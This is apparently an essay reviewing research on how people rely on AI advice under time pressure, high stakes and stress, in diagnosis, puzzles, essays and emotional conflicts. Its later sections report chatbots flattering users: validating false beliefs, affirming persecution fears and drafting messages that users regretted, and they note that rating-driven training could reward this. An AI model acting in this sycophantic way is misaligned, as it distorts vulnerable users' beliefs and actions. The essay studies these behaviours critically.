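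The third objection is that the models are out of date. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians. Those who saw warnings about doubtful recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, so the doctors without warnings were still accepting errors they could have caught. But the researchers again wrote the errors themselves, in three of the six cases. Using a newer model in such an experiment updates the text around the errors but doesn't test the mistakes that model actually makes.

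A strong model's own mistakes are rarer than the errors researchers design for studies, and may also be harder to notice. Researchers can make sure that a trained doctor is able to identify the errors they design, but checking might not catch the model's own.

Even so, the benefit of fewer errors would probably outweigh the harm of the remaining ones being harder to spot, because people already catch so few. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and people follow 80% of its wrong answers, they follow four wrong answers in every 100. If it is wrong 1% of the time and they catch none of the errors, they follow one. People would be worse off only if each remaining error did more than four times as much damage, which could happen if the errors were concentrated in difficult, high-stakes cases. To find out, researchers would have to show people real mistakes collected from a current model, instead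 of mistakes the researchers wrote themselves.

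## Whether time pressure and high stakes increase reliance

Most participants in the experiments on wrong advice could take as long as they liked, and few had much to lose, but doctors, analysts and students often consult an AI when a deadline is close or a lot depends on the answer. Time pressure could make people rely on the AI more, because they have less time to check its answers. It could also make them rely on it less, because asking a chatbot and reading the reply takes time, and someone with a few seconds left may prefer a hunch.

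Older research is mixed on whether time pressure increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation under time limits, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that people relied on it less when time was critical. They also cite two studies of anchoring. In one, people with little time stayed closer to an AI's prediction of students' performance. In the other, on consumer prices, time pressure made no clear difference.

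### More reliance and worse reliance

Someone who follows an AI more often under pressure isn't necessarily using it worse. In the earlier example, the person and the AI disagreed in 50 of 100 cases, and one of them was right each time. The table adds two ways a deadline might change the person's behaviour.

| | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | Follows the AI when they disagree | Right at the end |
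|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 30 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 36 of 50 | 79 |
| More reliance | 36 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 44 of 50 | 83 |
| Worse reliance | 26 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 | 73 |

In both cases the person resists wrong advice half as often as before, so readers can't distinguish the two cases if a study reports only this figure. But the person who relies more on the AI gets four more answers right, while the person who relies on it less selectively gets six fewer right, despite following it slightly less often.

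The example assumes that the person's first answers stay the same, but hurried people usually get worse at the task. If their judgement gets worse and the AI's doesn't, they have a good reason to rely on the AI more.

Greater reliance under time pressure is consistent with both the view that AI replaces reasoning and the view that reliance is usually sensible. The two views differ on whether people under pressure stay selective about when to rely on AI. They also differ on stakes, because the second view implies that people weigh the time and effort of checking, and so should check more carefully when more depends on the answer.

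### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure in their experiment on tumour-cell estimates. Of their 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and most had more than 15 years of experience. The participants judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell-detection program that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

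Average reliance, measured by the version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The rise was statistically significant but small. At these averages, a pathologist who starts at 20% and sees an AI estimate of 40% would settle on 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of three or four percentage points.

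When wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the final estimate missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because each average comes from only 19 widely varying cases and the difference could well be due to chance.

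The rise in reliance may also be partly an artefact of the measure, which treats any difference between a person's two estimates as a response to the AI. People with ten seconds to answer are probably less consistent, so their estimates would differ more even if they ignored the AI. A separate regression gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41) and the person's own estimate less (0.50 against 0.57), but noisier first estimates could produce some of that shift too.

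If the pathologists did rely more on the AI under time pressure, that was reasonable, because they were more accurate with it. When they worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Their average error was therefore lower when they had the AI and a countdown than when they had neither.

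### Puzzles with a 30-second limit

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the same kind of reasoning puzzles as in their first, with a chatbot available on every question but one. They randomly assigned 228 people to a 30-second limit per question and gave the other 257 unlimited time. If the time ran out, the answer counted as wrong.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
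| Used the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

These figures show no rise in reliance. People with the time limit opened the chatbot a little less often and followed its wrong answers about as often. The largest change in how they treated advice was that they followed right answers less. This is weak evidence that the limit made their reliance worse, because the test for whether it affected right and wrong advice differently was not significant (p = 0.10). Some of the drop may also come from people who read a right answer and ran out of time before entering it.

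Shaw and Nave argue that the time limit hurt accuracy less when people used the chatbot and it was right. Among people who used it at least twice, accuracy on those questions fell from 80.0% to 71.3% under the time limit, or about 9 points. Among people who used it once or never, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0%, or about 17 points. Users who got correct advice under the time limit also did far better than people who had neither a time limit nor the chatbot.

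Time pressure seems to reduce frequent users' accuracy less because they copy the chatbot's answers instead of taking time to work them out. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy also fell by only about 8 points, from 20.4% to 12.1%, but it was already low and had little room to fall. People chose how often to use the chatbot, so frequent users may have differed from the others in other ways. When Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments, they found that time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right, so having a correct chatbot available did not reduce the average loss.

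Shaw was more cautious on a conference call in April 2026, saying that time pressure and incentives shifted people's baseline performance, but that people who consulted the chatbot still adopted its answers very often (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"*, 2026).

### What the 12-point drop refers to

Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reported that the timer made people 12 percentage points less likely to correct the faulty AI. Despite this drop, hurried people did not become much more willing to accept wrong answers.

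The figure comes from the pooled analysis in the January 2026 version of the paper. It covers questions on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, and counts only the cases in which they rejected its answer and gave the right one. Under time pressure, that share fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share of cases in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%, so total rejections fell by only about 4 points, to 20%.

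In the second experiment's own results, rejections of wrong advice even rose slightly, from 25.4% to 27.7%. The two analyses may differ in how they treat questions on which people ran out of time. In both, the time limit had little effect on whether people rejected wrong advice. It had a much larger effect on whether they could then find the right answer, as it did when they had no chatbot.

Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of cognitive surrender, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no change to a tenfold increase. These odds compare surrender with successful correction, so they rise if fewer people can solve the puzzle, even when no more people follow the chatbot.

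### Essays written against a deadline

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a more open task than puzzles, which have one right answer that a chatbot can supply in full. Its 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's proposal to deal with water it had contaminated if lawsuits against it were dropped. They had to justify their decision in an essay based on seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy.

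In a pilot without a deadline, people took about 20 minutes. In the main experiment, some had 10 minutes and others had 30. Depending on their group, they could use a GPT-4o chatbot loaded with the documents for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for invented information, repetition and writing errors.

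| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start or throughout scored significantly higher than those who got it at the end, but neither group scored significantly higher than people who never had it. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between the four groups was significant.

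Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, reports that people with early or continuous access to a chatbot did better than those with late or no access when time was short, but worse when time was plentiful. The averages follow this pattern, but the comparisons between individual groups support only part of it. With 30 minutes, the two groups that started with the chatbot averaged about 1.2 points less than the other two. Treated as a single comparison, that gap is nearly three times its standard error. The reversal is therefore probably real, although combining groups after seeing the results makes a pattern look more certain than it is.

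There is stronger evidence that extra time helped some groups more than others. People who worked alone first gained three or four points from the extra 20 minutes. Those who had the chatbot throughout gained about one, and those who had it only at the start gained too little to rule out chance. Among people who worked alone first, those with 30 minutes made about two more arguments in their essays that did not appear in any chatbot reply than those with 10 minutes did. Among people who started with the chatbot, the increase was 0.3 or less. They seem to have settled early on what it gave them, which may explain why they gained less from the extra time.

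People who had the chatbot also remembered less when they had 30 minutes. Those who never had it could summarise the main ideas of 3.0 of the seven documents, significantly more than the 2.0 for those who had it throughout. People with early access scored 2.2, and their difference from the group without a chatbot was close to significant. With 10 minutes, every group recalled about two documents. Relying on the chatbot therefore made little difference to memory when people had too little time to read the documents properly.

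Late access helped people with 30 minutes in one way, by making their essays less one-sided than those of people without the chatbot. They made about as many arguments, but the gap between the number for and the number against the proposal was 3.4, compared with 4.4 for people without the chatbot. Some had written only arguments against the proposal, then asked the chatbot for pros and cons and added arguments for it.

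With 10 minutes, however, people with late access had the lowest average score of all. About 38% of them reported being unable to use the chatbot effectively. This fits the prediction that consulting an AI can take more time than a hurried person has.

Zhi and colleagues also measured how much of each essay's wording overlapped with the chatbot's replies. Among people who had the chatbot throughout, 64% of those given 10 minutes and 85% of those given 30 wrote essays with some overlap. Where there was overlap, it covered about half of the essay in both groups. By this measure, hurried people did not rely on the chatbot more. But the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted more errors, because the chatbot was meant to help and Zhi and colleagues found no case of it misrepresenting the documents when they tested it.

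### Hotel reviews with a timer or a penalty

Haduong and Smith compared two kinds of pressure in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Each of the 302 participants judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The ordinary scheme paid a $0.50 bonus for every correct answer. The second also deducted $0.80 for every wrong one. The third paid the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. The AI was right on half of the reviews. One group saw only its verdict, another also saw the words the verdict was based on highlighted, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

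With the timer, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations switched to right advice significantly less often and gave up their own right answers significantly more often. The group with highlighted words showed the same pattern. These results fit better with people getting worse at choosing when to follow the AI than with people simply following it more, which would have made them switch to right advice more often. Haduong and Smith, however, say that the timer made people rely more on the AI, and one participant did report simply going with its decision on timed reviews.

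The timer gave people enough time, but they rushed more than they needed to, taking 20 seconds per review compared with about 30 under the other two schemes. Haduong and Smith suspect that people were anxious about the countdown. If so, people may make poor use of advice because they feel hurried, even when they have enough time to consider it.

In earlier work, Cao and colleagues examined how time pressure affects people's agreement with AI recommendations, and Swaroop and colleagues (2024) varied both time pressure and whether people saw the advice before making a decision. According to Haduong and Smith, the second study used a medical diagnosis task adapted for laypeople and found limited evidence that time pressure lowers accuracy. It also suggested that slowing down people who rely too much on an AI could help them do better under pressure.

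### When more depends on the answer

When participants in the hotel experiment risked losing money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Without explanations, they were somewhat more likely than participants who faced no penalty to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. When highlighted words explained the advice, they followed correct advice more often than those who faced no penalty and resisted wrong advice about as well.

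*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found a clearer sign of harm. From X-ray-like images, 52 people judged whether invented creatures had a bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening, treatment was invasive, and participants believed they would lose a £4.50 bonus if they made too many mistakes.

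The group with higher stakes took longer to make decisions with the AI but was no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, these participants gave a wrong final answer significantly more often. They kept a right first answer against wrong advice in a median of 33% of cases, compared with 42% in the other group, a difference just short of significance. Following the AI every time would have given 70% accuracy, too low to earn any of the larger bonus. The AI had the same error rate on the practice images, which came with the correct diagnoses, so participants had some chance to learn how often it was wrong.

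In Johnson's study, when stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice. When stakes were high, this link disappeared but did not reverse, so the statistical model does not support Johnson's conclusion that people then deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. It is also unclear how much the scenario changed what people felt was at stake, because the typical participant in both groups gave the task the top rating for importance.

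These results seem to conflict with the maze experiments, in which higher pay reduced over-reliance, and with Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which payment and feedback together made people reject more wrong advice. The most likely explanation is that extra effort helps only if people can use it to find the error. Someone who looks longer at a maze or a reasoning puzzle can often find the mistake. But people judging hotel reviews on their own do little better than guessing, so a second look gives them little new information. Johnson similarly suggests that people could not confirm their own judgements because the images were so difficult, and may have handed responsibility to the AI.

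Responsibility could also affect reliance, separately from money. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 study by Gazit and colleagues, who surveyed managers and found that the pressure of responsibility made their reliance on AI less appropriate. But the managers only described what they would do, and nobody observed their decisions.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how people get the advice. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate without asking for it, so using it took almost no time or effort, and their reliance rose. In the puzzle experiment, people had to open a chat, ask a question and read the reply while the clock ran, and they used the chatbot slightly less. The same problem was worse for the essay writers who got the chatbot at the end of their 10 minutes. Time pressure should therefore increase the influence of an assistant that shows its answer unprompted,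 as many diagnostic tools and search engines do, more than that of one people have to consult.

The kind of answer people give also affects whether a study detects a change in reliance. A pathologist estimating a percentage can move a few points towards the AI's estimate, and an average will show the shift. Someone answering a puzzle either adopts the chatbot's answer or doesn't, so small changes in how much weight they give it may not show. In the pathology experiment, time pressure increased reliance measured on the percentage scale but did not change how often wrong advice pushed people across the threshold.

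The experiments mostly found little or no evidence that time pressure makes people follow wrong advice more often. The rate did not rise among the pathologists or in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. It rose in the hotel experiment, but people there also made less use of right advice. Hurried people were usually less accurate, and much of the loss came from their own reasoning, which also got worse under time pressure when they had no AI.

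All of these experiments used a countdown for a single question or essay. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each one has a timer. A countdown forces people to hurry over every image equally, but a pathologist with 60 slides to finish by the evening can hurry through the easy ones and spend longer on those where they disagree with the AI. They could then rely on the AI more without following more of its mistakes, provided that its mistakes are mostly on slides where they notice a disagreement. If they stop forming their own estimate on the slides that look easy, they won't notice when the AI's estimate differs from what theirs would have been.

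## Whether stress and emotional distress change how people take AI advice

Acute stress differs from time pressure because it changes the physical state of the person deciding. When a situation demands more than someone can handle, their heart speeds up and they start to sweat within seconds. Within minutes, their body releases more cortisol, a hormone that mobilises energy, and the level stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the stressful event. A nurse who has just dealt with a violent patient may therefore still be stressed while reading an AI's advice about the next patient, even with plenty of time to read it.

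Experiments with a countdown can't separate stress from lack of time, because a timer can also make people anxious. Researchers who want to study stress by itself usually stress people first and then give them a task.

### What acute stress does to hard decisions

The standard method for inducing stress in experiments is the Trier Social Stress Test. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski used it on 42 people, mostly university students, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025). They each spent five minutes preparing a speech to persuade a panel to hire them for their dream job, five minutes giving it, and five minutes counting down from 2,047 in steps of 17. Two supposed experts watched them. On another day, the same people talked about their hobbies with nobody watching, and counted up from zero in steps of 15. Cortisol in their saliva rose after the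 stressful version but not after the mild one.

After each version, participants solved 72 puzzles without any AI. Each puzzle showed eight items with weights and values, and participants had to decide whether some combination stayed within a weight limit and reached a target value (for example, at most 80 kg and at least $158). They had up to 40 seconds per puzzle and earned A$0.70 for each right answer. The puzzles suit this purpose because their answers don't depend on taste and solving them requires holding several possibilities in mind at once.

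Stress made people slightly worse at the puzzles. Doroc and colleagues focused on the 27 participants whose cortisol clearly rose. They answered about 80% of the puzzles correctly on average. A cortisol response one standard deviation higher went with a 1.7-percentage-point drop in accuracy and a 1.7-point increase in the chance of using the full 40 seconds. Most of the loss in accuracy came from puzzles on which they ran out of time. Accuracy on those puzzles was 4.5 points lower for the same increase in cortisol, while the drop on the other puzzles was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Stressed people who ran out of time also became more likely to answer that no combination existed, perhaps because they had not yet found one.

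In *Stressed and rushed?*, an article in Pursuit, the researchers report that stress had little effect on decision quality unless people were also under time pressure. But they noticed this pattern only after looking at the data. They also didn't vary time pressure separately from stress. Every puzzle had the same time limit, and people ran out of time partly because they were stressed.

Stress doesn't change every kind of decision. *Stress and risk* (Rose, 2023) found no significant change in people's attitudes to risk in a preregistered experiment with 194 participants. Reviewing earlier work, Doroc and colleagues report that acute stress tends to weaken working memory and flexible thinking, but improves learning from negative feedback. These effects could influence reliance on an AI in opposite ways, because a stressed person may find it harder to check an answer but learn faster from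 seeing the AI fail.

If stress lowers people's accuracy by only a point or two, that drop alone would not justify relying much more on an AI.

### Stressed people with an AI adviser

Few experiments have tested how stressed people use an AI's advice. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf randomly assigned people to stress and motivation conditions, using the Trier test to induce stress and money to motivate. Participants then tried to learn a pattern over many rounds, and in each round one of two AI partners gave them advice. One partner was much more reliable than the other, and the two swapped places every ten rounds.

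Stress and money both affected how much people relied on the more reliable partner, and money had the stronger effect. Reliance on the less reliable partner changed less, if at all. This doesn't fit well with the fear that stress makes people accept bad advice, because most of the bad advice came from the less reliable partner. If stress made people rely less on the more reliable partner, they mainly missed out on good advice, and if it made them rely on that partner more, it mainly helped them.

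People took longer to reject advice than to follow it, especially when it came from the reliable partner. Stressed people who were working for money made the slowest decisions. McGuire and Bernkopf think people deliberated more before overruling a good adviser. If so, stress didn't stop them from thinking, at least when they had a reason to get the answer right. But stress might simply have slowed them down.

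Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, used a much gentler method. Their 36 participants read a short text about a COVID-19 emergency and imagined themselves in it for three minutes. Twelve read a mild version, 12 a more serious one and 12 a severe one. Everyone then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to stock, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from an AI adviser called NAO.

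People who read the severe text trusted NAO less than those who read the mild one, with average scores of 3.69 and 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to NAO's choice when it disagreed with theirs. When choosing supplies for a group of people, the most stressed participants switched in 55% of disagreements, compared with 30% for the least stressed.

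With 12 people in each group, this experiment was too small to show much about behaviour. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that the effect of stress on switching in the group task could be anywhere from a 4-point decrease to a 54-point increase. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more, and detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 180 people per group. The lack of a significant change is therefore not evidence that stress has no effect on reliance. The difference in trust is less likely to be due to chance, but its size is also very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6 points.

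Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that imagining a text was a weak way to cause stress. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose significantly only in the group that imagined the severe text. Because the quarantine choices had no right answers, the experiment couldn't have shown whether anyone's reliance became more or less appropriate, even with many more participants.

### Why trust and behaviour can separate

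Whether people follow advice depends on both how much they trust the adviser and how good they think their own judgement is. If stress made someone doubt the AI and themselves about equally, they would have no reason to switch to the AI's answer more or less often.

Some of Yang and colleagues' participants described something like this. One person in the most stressed group felt unsure when choosing for others, so they almost always followed NAO. Five others in that group also said they were more inclined to consider its suggestions for the group's supplies, because they thought it would know better than they did what most people need. Nobody in the least stressed group described this. But Yang and colleagues did not measure people's confidence in their own choices, so the explanation rests on interviews with a few people who may have worked out their reasons afterwards.

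Even without stress, how much people trust an aid can differ from how much they depend on it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people identify colours with an automated aid. For one group the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct, and for the other it got worse by the same amount. The groups reported similar trust in the aid throughout, but their dependence on it rose and fell with its reliability. People may adjust to an aid's performance from one answer to the next without revising their general opinion of it.

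### What emergency workers describe

Ambulance crews face more stress than a laboratory can ethically cause. For *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical workers across the United States in mid-2025 about how they work under pressure and what they expect from AI.

Some workers described tunnel vision, concentrating on the most urgent treatment and missing other information. One contrasted this with calmer calls, where there might be 15 minutes to chat with an elderly patient and learn their medical history. An AI's drug suggestion could be wrong because of something in that history, which a worker with tunnel vision would be less likely to know.

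Nine of the 25 said that in an emergency people fall back on their training, working through basic steps and written protocols, rather than rise to the occasion. Hou and colleagues connect this with an earlier simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, in which paramedics treated a cardiac patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse.

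This suggests that the effect of stress on an AI's influence would depend on how people had trained with it. A crew that has practised comparing the AI's suggestion with the patient's pulse and blood pressure might still do so on a stressful call. A worker who has only read about that check would probably skip it, and might not consult the AI at all. This is an inference from how crews use protocols. Neither the interviews nor the simulation tested AI advice.

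Emergency workers have also learned to check unreliable information from dispatchers. In 19 of the interviews, workers described how information gets distorted on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. One had often been sent out for abdominal pain and found a patient in full cardiac arrest. The crews now expect such errors and assess each scene for themselves, even under great pressure. But they have had frequent and obvious feedback about dispatch errors, which a user of a usually accurate AI would not get.

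Stress may also help some people. Hou and colleagues cite research in which its effect depends on whether people feel able to cope. Those who do may become more attentive, while those who feel overwhelmed tend to remember less and organise tasks badly. The same emergency could therefore make an experienced paramedic better at spotting an AI's mistake but make a new paramedic worse at it.

### How distress and agreement could feed each other

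Someone who writes to a chatbot in the middle of a divorce is in a different position from a paramedic on a call. The distress may last for months, the question is often about other people's motives, and the chatbot hears only one side. Studies of stress, flattering chatbots and dependence together suggest how this could go wrong:

1. Distress narrows the options and explanations a person considers.
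2. The person describes the problem from their own side, and the chatbot affirms that account.
3. The person becomes surer of being right.
4. They seek other people's views less, so fewer people question the account.
5. They return to the chatbot, which again responds mostly to what they have told it.

Some steps in this sequence have much better support than others. Researchers have repeatedly found that chatbots affirm people's accounts, and experiments show that people are surer of themselves after an affirming reply than after a critical one. The evidence that people then turn away from others is mostly correlational. There is some evidence that people consider fewer options under acute stress, but none of the studies described here measured this in distressed people using a chatbot. None of them followed the same people through the whole sequence, either.

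### Distress in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. Anthropic gives the example of someone going through a rough patch who asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, it may distort the person's beliefs. If it tells them to put self-protection before communication, it may replace values they actually hold. If it drafts an angry message that they send unchanged, they have done something they might not have done otherwise.

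To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The software then grouped and summarised similar cases.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
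| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates count conversations with the potential for distortion, not actual harm. Sharma and colleagues note that a doctor's visit has similar potential, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

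The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating would meet this standard even if the human had chosen "severe". The rates also count conversations, not people, so we can't tell from them how many users were affected over a year.

About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, meaning the user seemed to be unsafe or in an acute crisis. Many of these users had several troubles at once, such as bereavement, illness, abuse or debt. The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort their judgement. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual distortion were also more common when the user appeared more vulnerable.

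This doesn't show that distress made people easier to mislead. The same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same text, so a user's delusional fears could raise both scores. People in crisis also ask more about relationships and health, where these problems were most common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. Comparing calm and distressed people who ask the same question would be more informative.

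Sharma and colleagues' summaries support the idea that Claude's agreement with users is a large part of the problem. In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude most often did so by validating what the user already thought, and it seldom invented facts. Most of these users built on Claude's replies, and their claims usually grew as the conversation went on. Few tested those claims against reality. The beliefs most often at risk were about what other people were thinking. In severe cases, Claude told users that ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, proved that someone was persecuting them.

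When people wanted help with actions, they often asked Claude to write messages to partners, relatives or former partners. Some sent the messages as written and soon regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have followed their own intuition. This resembles what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, except that these users openly asked the chatbot to decide. People pushed back more often on help with actions than on moral verdicts, but most accepted what they got.

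In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings would therefore be a poor way to find the people most in need of correction, and training a chatbot on the ratings could make the problem worse.

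### Experiments with flattering chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. "Sycophantic" means excessively agreeable or flattering. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online posts where a community had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

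The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people would have blamed them, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their past to a chatbot and discussed it over eight rounds of messages. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval.

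| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant taking steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval.

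The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. In the live chat, approval left people about one point more confident that they were right, on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Those are still sizeable differences for a single conversation.

The experiments don't show how much of the gap came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, but included no neutral chatbot. Approval may have made people surer, disapproval may have made them less sure, or both. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. This makes a neutral comparison hard to design and suggests that a chatbot may encourage people without openly agreeing with them.

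It is also hard to say who was right in the real conflicts, since nobody heard from the other person. Some people need support for their own view of events. Someone whose partner has spent years telling them that the abuse is their fault, for example, may be better off feeling more certain that they are in the right.

Participants were not in distress. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately chose fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chat to avoid upsetting people. The effects of the chatbot's approval held after the researchers adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so people don't need to be vulnerable to be influenced by it. But the experiments can't show whether distressed people are more easily influenced. They might be if they are desperate for reassurance, but a chatbot's agreement may change little if they are already certain.

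Cheng and colleagues found a possible reason why approval made people less willing to repair things with the other person. In its approving replies, the chatbot mentioned that person less often and gave less consideration to their point of view. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of the chatbot's replies, and it doesn't show that participants later asked fewer friends for advice. Even someone who talks to nobody else could hear the other person's side from a chatbot that raised it.

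Participants also rated the approving replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. Many called the flattering chatbot objective or fair. In the experiment with labels, people rated replies more highly when they believed a human had written them, but approval influenced them about equally whether the label said human or AI. This fits Ganapini and colleagues' view that following an AI is ordinary deference, and it is another case in which people trusted advice less without being less influenced by it.

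Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found a related effect when an AI contradicted common moral views. In dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several, an AI voice that gave reasons influenced people's answers about as much as a unanimous group of people did. An AI that gave only its answer had less effect. Chatbots nearly always give reasons, so people in distress may be open to their moral judgments even when those judgments are unflattering.

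Newer chatbots may agree with users less readily. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. But the share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the models, the people who chose to give ratings, or users' growing willingness to discuss personal troubles.

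### Loneliness, dependence and comfort

To find out whether chatbots draw people away from others, researchers have to follow users for longer than one conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

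People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on it, meaning they felt they needed it or were upset to be without it. These comparisons adjust for how lonely, sociable and dependent people were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and events during the month could have affected both their chatbot use and their loneliness. For example, someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots cause people to withdraw.

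The differences between randomly assigned groups were small and mixed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. People using either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but this advantage shrank with heavier use. Even these comparisons don't fully isolate the effects of the assigned versions, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which itself depended on the version people got.

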